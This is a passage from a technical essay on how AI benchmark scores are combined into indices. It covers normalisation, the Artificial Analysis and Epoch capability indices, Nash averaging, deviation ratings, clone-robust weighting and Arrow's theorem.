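A geometric mean is also sensitive to very small scores. Going from 1% to 2% raises it as much as going from 40% to 80%. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, and most open-weight models score under 10% on it. If the index were a weighted geometric mean, a model that passed two of these tasks instead of one would score 11% higher overall, since 2^0.15 ≈ 1.11.

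Percentages add a further problem, because the geometric mean can rank two systems differently depending on whether the tester reports successes or failures. Suppose system A gets 98% and 60% on two tests, and system B gets 90% and 66%. The geometric mean of the success rates is 76.7 for A and 77.1 for B, so B leads. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 8.9 for A and 18.4 for B, so A leads. The arithmetic mean puts A ahead either way, by 79 to 78 on successes and 21 to 22 on failures.

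So the geometric mean suits quantities such as speeds and earnings better than exam scores. Even for running times it isn't always the best choice. Someone who runs both programs once a day cares about the total time, which can be calculated without a reference computer because both times are in the same unit.

### Ways to put scores on one scale

Most AI indices take an arithmetic mean of benchmark scores but differ in how they transform the scores first. The simplest choice is to leave percentages as they are, in which case a benchmark's influence depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. If every model scores between 90% and 92%, the benchmark hardly affects the ranking, even with a large weight.

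Another method subtracts the score that a model would get by guessing. Four-option questions give a guesser 25%, and ten-option questions give 10%. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2, now retired, rescaled its multiple-choice scores so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100:

normalised score = 100 × (score − guessing rate) / (100 − guessing rate)

Correcting for chance can change the order. Suppose A gets 50% on a four-option test and 50% on a ten-option test, while B gets 40% and 61%. B's average is higher on the raw scores, 50.5 to 50, but A's is higher after the correction, 38.9 to 38.3. The change is justified because a point on the four-option test represents more knowledge than a point on the ten-option test. However, a model at chance level now gets zero, which rules out a geometric mean.

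A tester can also divide each score by a human result, as ARC-AGI-3 does with the number of actions. If people get 90% on one test and 30% on another, a point on the second counts three times as much. These weights depend on which people take the tests, so the choice between experts and volunteers can affect which model ranks first.

Setting a human reference point for Elo ratings only shifts every rating by the same amount. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in June 2026 the firm set human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. In September it instead set one of DeepSeek's models at 1600. This change can't reorder the models, but readers could no longer tell from a model's rating alone whether it had passed the experts.

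The last common method gives 0 to the worst model on each test and 1 to the best. Any change of unit cancels out, including an added constant. But the scale now depends on who enters, as this example shows:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average without D | Average with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 40 | – | 0 |

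D is useless on the first test and stretches its scale, which makes A's lead there look smaller and puts B first.

A subtler version appears on the small site *LLM Benchmark Results*. One of its composites gives the Epoch Capabilities Index, described below, a weight of 30% × (1 − width of the model's confidence interval / spread of the listed models' scores). For a model with an interval 6 points wide, the weight is 24% if the spread is 30 points, but 27% if adding a weak model widens the spread to 60.

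| Normalisation | Does a change of unit cancel out? | What can still reorder the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | A change of unit |
| Guessing rate | Yes | A different number of answer options |
| Human reference | Yes | A different group of people |
| Best and worst model | Yes | A model joining or leaving |

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of this index, from November 2026, has nine evaluations and four categories that count for 25% each. The last column below shows how much the index rises if a model gets one more item completely right.

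| Category | Evaluation | Items | Weight | Index points per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | (Elo) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
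| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 (accuracy only) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

One CritPt problem, a piece of research-level physics, counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond because the weights of the evaluations are fixed in advance. Fixed weights also stop a benchmark from gaining influence by adding questions, but they make the index noisier. If we treat CritPt's 40 problems as a sample of many possible ones, a score of 61% has a standard error of up to 7.7 points, or 0.77 index points. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one point, 58 to 57.

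The components don't all measure the same kind of quantity. For example, GDP.pdf uses all-pass scoring, while AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two scores, accuracy with a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination rate" with a weight of 5%. A model that declined to answer every question would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination, so zero on this index doesn't mean zero ability. This doesn't affect rankings based on an arithmetic mean, because adding the same constant to every model's score doesn't change their order.

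AA-Briefcase is the only component that isn't a percentage. In it, agents work on projects that would take a team several weeks, and a panel of language models compares their reports in pairs. Artificial Analysis also turns the results of a pass-or-fail rubric into artificial matches, fits a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges, and sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. It then converts the combined rating:

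component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The Elo component has a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points are worth 15 × 100 / 2000 = 0.75 index points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led the component with 1812 when version 5 came out, got 9.8 of the possible 15 points. On FrontierCode, which has the same weight, a model gains 0.75 index points by improving its score by five percentage points. The index therefore treats a five-point gain on FrontierCode as equal to a 100-point Elo gain, which raises a model's expected result against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

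Nothing in the data supports that exchange rate. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000 instead of 2000, the same Elo gap would count twice as much, and models with close scores could swap ranks. The subtracted 500 matters much less, since another value would shift all models' scores equally, except those at the limits. The formula satisfies unit invariance in a practical sense, because Artificial Analysis could convert the 500 and the 2000 if it reported its Elo ratings on another scale.

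Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Elo rating for the index when it adds the model to the index. A published score therefore doesn't fall just because a new model has changed the rating gaps between older ones.

The drawback is that the frozen ratings come from different fits. Suppose A enters at 1500 and rises to 1540 in later fits, as matches with new opponents accumulate. B then enters at 1530. B scores 0.23 points higher than A on the index, although A is 10 Elo points ahead in the current fit. An unlucky first estimate is also never corrected.

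The freeze lasts only until the method changes. In September 2026 alone, Artificial Analysis replaced the judges for the pairwise comparisons and then changed the fitting model. It reports that the second change shifted the ratings but "largely preserved" their order, so the ratings fell slightly short of even the weakest version of invariance, which requires the order to stay the same.

### When the tests themselves change

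Version 5 replaced much of the index in October 2026. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science took over 30% of the weight, mostly from three tests that Artificial Analysis removed. Another 35% went to revised versions of older tests, so only 35% stayed with the same tests as before. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from 3 points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis. (Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. Among models with released weights, the best was 26 points behind.)

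Two components account for more than half of the 12-point gap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Kimi scored 34%, a difference worth 3.75 index points. On HLE-Diamond they scored 68% and 37%, which adds another 3.1 points. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so an index with more weight on that test would have shown a smaller gap.

Part of the widening is a change of scale. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and the same difference for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. If version 5 stretches most gaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2, the old 3 points would become 4.5 to 6. The rest of the widening probably reflects skills that the older tests covered less.

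A change in a benchmark's content can hide a change in its unit, as CritPt shows. The second version has 70 problems, but the index drops the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, but the first solves 24 of the remaining 40 and the second solves 16. The gap between them is 11.4 percentage points on all 70 problems and 20 points on the remaining 40. The difference is eight problems in both cases, but because CritPt's weight in the index is still 10%, those eight problems now affect the index 1.75 times as much.

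Another possible cause is that some developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are. In version 5, for the first time, most of the index uses private questions or answers. But tuning can't be the main cause, since the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public.

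The invariance requirement covers only changes that leave the models' ability and the test's purpose unchanged, so new content doesn't by itself violate it. Artificial Analysis wanted the index to cover scientific research and code that a maintainer would accept, and the new tests provide evidence about both. The two versions of the index measure different things, so neither 3 nor 12 is the true gap.

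Putting scores from both versions on one chart would be a mistake. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 re-scored only the newest models. The leader has changed since the launch. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, seven points above Opus 5.5. That comparison is fair because both scores come from version 5.

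### Estimating one ability from many tests

Globaia switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats benchmark scores as evidence about a single hidden ability. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and the index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

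For a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score is 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is therefore better at separating models whose capability is near its difficulty.

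Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026.

The main advantage of fitted abilities is that models don't all have to take the same tests. If they do, a fitted ability may add little to the plain average. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model, a simpler version in which every question has the same slope. On a shared test set, the models ranked in the same order by fitted ability as by average score.

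The ECI largely solves the problem of units for percentages, because it estimates a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark. If a benchmark became harder in a way that cut every model's odds of success by the same factor, its estimated difficulty would rise and the models' estimated capabilities would stay about the same. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings.

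Perfect scores cause the same kind of trouble as zeros in a geometric mean. No finite capability predicts exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters such a score as 99.9%. On the ARC-AGI curve, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability of about 178, and 99% to about 167. A model's other results dampen the effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value still affects the index.

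Duplicating a benchmark also changes the results, because the fit treats every score as separate evidence about ability. Entering a benchmark twice would pull the estimated capabilities towards its scores and make the uncertainty look smaller. Splitting a benchmark in two and entering both halves would have the same effect.

The index also violates independence of other entrants, because a new model's results can change the estimated difficulties and slopes, and through them the estimated capabilities of older models. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly even for models with no new data, and Globaia puts the shifts at a few points. Fixing the scores of two models can also shift the others. If new results widened the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%, the rescaling would shrink all other distances, and Claude Fable 5.2 would fall from 174 to about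 172.

Epoch AI could prevent this by keeping the benchmarks' curves fixed. It already does so in most of its *Domain-specific ECI* scores. These take the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from one field such as mathematics. With fixed curves, a better result on any benchmark would always raise a model's estimate, unlike in METR's curve fit. But an early mistake about a benchmark's difficulty would remain in every later score, as with frozen Elo ratings.

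Artificial Analysis launched its own index of this kind, the Progress Index v1, together with version 5. The firm describes it as a scale that stays consistent over time, so readers can compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory to estimate general capability from the firm's own evaluations, according to its *AI Trends*. If the firm refits the whole index for each new model, old scores will move, as they do in the ECI. If it keeps the old curves instead, scores will depend on which models were available when it first fitted those curves.

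The Progress Index charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, which favours models with many settings. If five settings are equally good and each estimate has an independent error of one point, the highest of the five estimates will on average be 1.2 points too high. A developer could therefore gain slightly by offering more near-identical settings of the same model.

### Rankings are more stable than distances

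An index used to measure the speed of progress must have meaningful distances between models as well as a correct ranking. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of ten ECI points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the assumed shape of the curve. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be a 16-fold increase. Progress that looks linear on a graph of ECI scores would therefore look exponential on a graph of time horizons. *General capability* concludes that neither kind of graph really measures capability, and offers no better scale.

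Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much the distances can matter. Zhu estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to the ECI's, and found that the price of a given level of ability was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out the benchmarks whose questions models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of the original estimate. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters to an economist measuring how fast prices are falling, even if it makes little difference to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better.

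## Rating methods that ignore copies

The plain mean, Bradley–Terry ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index all give extra influence to anything that appears in the data twice. A tester can delete duplicates by hand, but finding them all is hard in a large collection of models and prompts. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rule that makes this search unnecessary by deriving the weights from the results. They called it Nash averaging, after the Nash equilibrium in game theory.

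### How Nash averaging works

The tester starts by converting each win rate into log-odds:

a(i, j) = ln(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i))

This is positive if i is the favourite, zero if the two are even, and a(j, i) = −a(i, j). In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, every entry is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with a plus or a minus sign:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
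| A | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| B | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |

Now imagine two people who each secretly pick a model. The first receives the number in the table from the second, so one person's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Both may pick at random, choosing model j with probability pⱼ. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that no choice of model can beat on average:

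Σ a(i, j) × pⱼ ≤ 0 for every model i, summing over j

In the cycle, only equal probabilities work, because someone who picked A more often than B would lose on average to an opponent who always picked C. Some tables have several equilibria. In that case the tester takes the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which is the one that spreads the probability most evenly. These probabilities are the weights, and the rating of model i is

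rating = Σ a(i, j) × pⱼ

A model's rating is its average log-odds of beating an opponent drawn from the equilibrium. No rating can exceed zero, and every model with positive weight in the equilibrium has a rating of zero.

If a copy of C joins the cycle, the two Cs share C's weight:

| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight before | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Weight after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
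| Nash rating after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain mean of log-odds after | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

All the Nash ratings stay at zero, while the plain mean now puts B first.

If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the other models' ratings are their log-odds against it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, the gaps between Nash ratings therefore equal the gaps between Bradley–Terry strengths. A new model that loses on average to the equilibrium mixture gets zero weight and leaves all other ratings unchanged, however many copies of it join. A strong new model can still change the other ratings.

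### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Balduzzi and colleagues state a theorem that their ratings have the properties they want. The ratings don't change when somebody adds a copy, and they are continuous in a weak sense, explained below. They also agree with intuition in two simple cases. All models get equal weights exactly when every model's mean log-odds is zero, as in the cycle, and the strongest model gets all the weight if a single strength per model explains all the results.

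Copying a model adds a row and a column to the game that are identical to existing ones. If the copied model's probability in an equilibrium of the original game is divided between the two versions in any way, every opponent faces the same odds as before, so this is an equilibrium of the larger game. Conversely, adding the two probabilities turns any equilibrium of the larger game into one of the original. If the original game has only one equilibrium, no rating can change, and entropy only makes the two versions' shares equal.

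If there are several equilibria, the proof is incomplete, because it doesn't show that the greatest entropy picks corresponding equilibria in the two games. Sometimes it doesn't. Suppose that A and B are exactly even and that both beat C and D, with these log-odds:

| | Against C | Against D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

Any division of the probability between A and B is an equilibrium, and the one with the greatest entropy gives each of them 1/2. C's rating is then −(1 + 2)/2 = −1.5 and D's is −(2.5 + 1)/2 = −1.75. After a copy of B is added, the equilibrium with the greatest entropy gives 1/3 each to A, B and the copy. C's rating falls to −1.67 and D's rises to −1.5, so D overtakes C. This violates even the weakest version of invariance, which only requires the ranking to stay the same.

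The damage is limited because models with a positive weight stay at zero regardless, and a game has several equilibria only if the data contain a coincidence such as an exact tie. Such ties are rare among win rates based on thousands of votes but common in pass/fail tables.

### Tasks as opponents

For a table of scores, one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. The equilibrium gives each task a weight, and an agent's rating is the weighted mean of its scores. In the earlier example of copied questions, model A scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and model B scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The equilibrium weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.2:

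A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

If the tester enters the third question twice, each copy gets a weight of 0.1 and both ratings stay at 0.54. Under the plain mean, entering it twice moved B from second place to first.

This invariance has a serious drawback. The first question has no weight, so A's lead of 40 percentage points on it doesn't affect the ratings, and A could improve to 100% there without raising its own. The harm would be even greater if the builders added a question with a wrong answer key, which both models always failed, because the second player would always pick it and both ratings would be zero.

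Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results of 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included learning systems such as DQN and Rainbow, a human player, and a baseline that pressed buttons at random. The human tied with the best learning systems. Balduzzi and colleagues inferred that AI had not yet surpassed people at these games, and that its high average scores came from a collection with too many games that suited it.

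All agents with a positive weight tie automatically, as A and B do above. The tie therefore shows that the human was relatively strong on some of the games that the best systems found hard, not that the human was equally good overall. The solver that Balduzzi and colleagues used may not have found the equilibrium with the greatest entropy. The tie would appear in every equilibrium, but the choice of equilibrium could affect agents further down.

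The games also had to share a scale, so Balduzzi and colleagues subtracted each game's lowest score and then divided by the highest, which put all results between 0 and 1. Like any scale set by the best and worst scores, this one can change when a new agent is added, unless that agent is a copy. If a new agent raised the record on a game, that game would look harder for the older agents, and the equilibrium could give it more weight.

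### Sudden jumps and loss of control

A tiny change in the data can change the weights completely. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by mixing a cycle with a clear ranking, where ε is the strength of the ranking:

| Match | Log-odds for the first model |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | 1 + ε |
| B against C | 1 + ε |
| C against A | 1 − 2ε |

When ε is below 1/2, the results form a cycle. The weights of A, B and C are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, and all three ratings are zero. Above 1/2, A beats both rivals and gets all the weight, so B's rating becomes −(1 + ε). B's rating drops from 0 to −1.5 as ε passes 1/2, a fall of about 260 Elo points.

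At that point, A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If C wins 50.1% of its matches against A, all three models tie. If C wins 49.9%, B is 260 points behind the other two, although none of B's own results have changed. No realistic number of votes would be enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

The theorem's continuity guarantee doesn't prevent this. It ensures only that if no log-odds change by more than δ, the old weights remain nearly unbeatable, since no opponent can gain more than δ against them. A smoother approximation to the equilibrium exists, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that it isn't invariant to copies.

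They also acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user. In the help desk example, model A scored 95% on passwords and 50% on refunds, and model B scored 80% and 90%. Nash averaging gives passwords a weight of 0.73 whether they make up a tenth of the messages or nine tenths, so both models get 0.83. Passwords actually make up 80% of the messages, so the company should choose A.

The method described so far also has a practical difficulty, because it needs a result for every pairing. Lanctot and colleagues adapted it in 2026 for testers who collect results one at a time. Their version uses two learning algorithms that play against each other, because the average of their choices approaches an equilibrium.

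### Rewarding tasks that separate models

The second player in the Atari game looks for tasks with low scores, so hopeless tasks attract the weight. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid this by adding a third player. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks a task:

first model player: score(m₁, t) − score(m₂, t)

second model player: score(m₂, t) − score(m₁, t)

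task player: |score(m₁, t) − score(m₂, t)|

The task player now earns nothing for choosing a question that every model fails. Liu and colleagues use a similar game, with prompts as tasks, but penalize the second model player for picking the same model as the first.

Neither game is zero-sum, because the task player's gain is not the others' loss, so the choice of equilibrium matters much more. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a car built for one is worse for the other. In their test on language models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomises and computed 128 in which players do, each of which gives a different set of ratings.

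Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy is no longer safe, as Liu and colleagues show with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 12, and if both swerve, both score 0. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with a probability of 11/12. In the other two, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. The first equilibrium has the greatest entropy, but if we list "go straight" twice, it has the least, because a driver who always goes straight can now split that choice between two identical options. We would then choose a different equilibrium, and the ratings would change.

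### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid having to select one equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a referee draws a choice for every player from a joint distribution σ, and no player would gain on average by committing to a fixed choice beforehand. A model's rating is the average gain from such a commitment:

rating(m) = Σ σ(choices) × (payoff after switching to m − payoff without switching)

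No rating is above zero, since otherwise a player would want to switch. The method first makes the largest gain as small as possible and fixes the ratings of the options that reach this limit. It then repeats this for the remaining options until every option has a rating. Each round is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The procedure uses only the largest gain, and repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum. Entropy, by contrast, depends on the number of options. In the example with the incomplete proof, a two-player deviation rating gives both C and D −1.6, with or without the copy of B. Marris and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of Nash averaging, but the two can give different ratings when there are several equilibria, as they do here.

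Deviation ratings are also invariant to mixtures. If a new entrant behaves like A half the time and like B the other half, its rating is the average of theirs, and no other rating changes. Marris and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. When most entrants play mixtures close to paper, a plain average favours scissors, but all entrants have the same deviation rating.

Marris and colleagues tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task, using results from August 2024. The method tied four models for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was unusually good at something, such as Claude at generating code and Gemini at writing summaries. The plain average and Elo gave almost identical ratings, and both separated the four models.

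Marris and colleagues regard such ties as a strength, since there is no neutral way to rank models with different specialities. That is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but someone choosing one model would need to add weights for their own purposes.

They also repeated the Atari analysis with newer, stronger learning systems. The human, who had tied for first in 2018, came 18th of 20 under the plain average and seventh under the three-player deviation rating, while three AI systems tied for first.

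It is hard to show that one rating method is better than another, and Marris and colleagues rely mainly on proofs about the properties of deviation ratings. In their one practical test, they repeatedly rated a small population of game-playing strategies and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with random new ones. Both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to an equilibrium in a simple poker game, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game where the players' interests partly overlapped. This is some evidence that deviation ratings can guide development, though random replacement is very different from how companies train language models.

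### Affinity entropy

Liu and colleagues keep the idea of choosing an equilibrium by entropy but change the entropy so that copies count once. In the version they tested, if the only similar options are exact copies, the formula becomes

affinity entropy = 1 − Σ (total weight of each group of copies)²

Suppose the four options are A and three copies of B. Ordinary entropy is greatest when each option has a weight of 1/4, which gives the Bs 3/4 in total. Affinity entropy is greatest when A has 1/2 and the Bs share 1/2, however they divide it. Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest affinity entropy would also fix Nash averaging in the example above, because B and its copy would keep a combined weight of 1/2.

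For options that are similar but not identical, the formula first blends each option's weight with those of its neighbours. The similarity of two options is

K = e^(−D / (2σ)²)

where D is the average squared difference between their payoffs, and σ is a width that the tester chooses. Exact copies have a similarity of 1, and very different options have a similarity close to 0.

Liu and colleagues start from the distribution with the greatest affinity entropy. To find a Nash equilibrium, they set the players' initial choices close to this distribution and gradually make the players more responsive to their payoffs. They also calculate a coarse correlated equilibrium, choosing the one closest to this distribution.

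They tested both new methods on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the 17, judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. After they added 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen significantly, but under both new methods it stayed in first place even with 500 copies. The rankings did change when they selected the equilibrium by ordinary entropy instead.

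Without the extra prompts, the new rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. Three models tied for first under the coarse correlated equilibrium, but the Nash equilibrium separated them.

Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality because Gemini was also the judge, as Liu and colleagues warn. The evidence on copies is much stronger, because the judgements of the original prompts stayed the same when copies were added.

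Liu and colleagues also added small random errors to the copies' payoffs, so the copies were no longer exact. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, but the rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 extra prompts.

Either method would be hard to use on Arena, mainly because both games need a result for every model on every task or prompt, and an Arena vote covers only two models. The complete table for this test took 500 × 136 × 8 = 544,000 judgements. People couldn't supply that many for each update, so the leaderboard would have to use a language model as judge. Some researchers also reject the goal of ignoring copies, because they regard prompts as voters whose repeated votes should count.

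### Weights based on distance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer approach near-copies without a game. The tester supplies a distance between every two tasks, and a formula turns the distances into weights. Such a formula should meet five requirements:

- Every task has a weight above zero.
- Tasks in equivalent positions have equal weights.
- Tasks that are close together have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the tasks slightly changes the weights only slightly.
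- Adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of distant tasks.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the second and third requirements conflict with a stronger version of the last one. Under that version, which seems natural, a task and its near-copies would together have about the same weight as the task had alone. Suppose that task O is far from X, Y and Z, which are near-copies of one another. O then has a weight of about 1/2, and the other three share the remaining half.

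| Arrangement | O | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y and Z are much closer to each other than to X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X, Y and Z are equally far apart | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the first row, Y and Z are almost the same task, so together they should weigh as much as X. This holds however close X is to them, as long as Y and Z are much closer to each other. X would then weigh twice as much as Y or Z even when all three are nearly identical, although tasks that close should have nearly equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the fixed group total and keep the five weaker requirements.

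Their formula draws a ball of radius r around each task. Each point in space divides one vote equally among the tasks whose balls contain it, and a task's weight is its share of all the votes. Here is the result for three tasks on a line, where one is far away from the other two:

| Distance between the two closer tasks | Weight of each | Weight of the distant task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
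| 0.2 r | 26.2% | 47.6% |
| r | 30% | 40% |
| 2r or more | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The discount disappears gradually as the tasks become less similar, so the tester doesn't have to divide them into families the way METR does. An exact calculation can be infeasible when there are many tasks, but random sampling approximates it well.

However, developers often represent texts as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where balls hardly overlap even when their centres are close together. In 1,000 dimensions, two balls whose centres are 0.2 r apart share only about 0.15% of their volume, compared with 90% on a line. The two tasks would therefore count almost fully as separate unless the tester chose a much larger radius.

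Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed related weights in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, for training models on human preferences between answers. They base an answer's weight on the size of the region of space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that near-copies can then have very different weights. For example, if three answers lie at 0, 0.01 and 1 on a line from 0 to 1, their regions cover 0.5%, 50% and 49.5% of it. The two near-copies together get about as much weight as either would without the other, but almost all of it goes to the one at 0.01.

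Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the tester, and this may be the hardest part. The tester can compute a distance based on wording before testing any model, but similarly worded tasks may produce different results. A distance based on models' results captures what matters for the score, but it can change whenever the tester adds a new model. That would change the task weights and therefore the comparison between two older models.

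## Requirements that cannot all be met together

Nash averaging and deviation ratings are unaffected by copies, but they don't let the tester choose the weights. Theorems about voting show that some conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. To apply them, we treat each test as a voter, each model as a candidate, and the test's ranking of the models by score as its ballot.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of modest demands if there are at least three candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. The demands are:

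- **Any results:** the rule works for every possible combination of test rankings.
- **A coherent ranking:** if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- **Unanimity:** if every test puts A above B, so does the rule.
- **Independence:** the order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no single test whose order the rule always follows.

Independence in this sense implies the weak version of independence of other entrants, because adding a model doesn't change how A and B rank against each other on any test.

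Three tests are enough to show the conflict for a rule that treats all tests alike and all models alike. Under independence, such a rule must treat every two-to-one split between a pair of models the same way. If it ranks the majority's choice higher, and the tests rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A is above B, B is above C and C is above A, which isn't a coherent ranking. If it ranks the majority's choice lower, the same tests produce the reverse cycle. If it declares a tie, and the tests rank the models ACB, ABC and CAB, then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A must tie with B, although all three tests put A above B. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that favour some tests over others.

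Every rule based on rankings therefore gives up at least one demand:

| Rule | What it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Mean win rate, or Bradley–Terry with equally frequent pairs | Independence |
| Majority of tests on each pair of models | A coherent ranking |
| Ranking by one chosen test | No dictator |
| Alphabetical order | Unanimity |
| Majority, but only for suites where it produces no circles | Any results |

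An example with nine tests from Zhang and Hardt shows two of these failures:

| Number of tests | Ranking | Ranking after D joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Across nine tests, model A beats B on six, B beats C on seven and C beats A on five, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle. Ranking by mean win rate avoids the cycle and ties A and B at 56%. But adding a model D that ranks directly below B on every test puts B ahead of A, 70% to 59%, although the order of A and B is the same on every test as before. For a rule that uses only rankings, D is a copy of B.

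### Using the size of the scores

The first table omits the mean score because Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it. The mean uses the distances between models' scores as well as their order, and it compares models A and B using only their own scores. Using it requires treating a point on one test as worth a fixed number of points on every other test.

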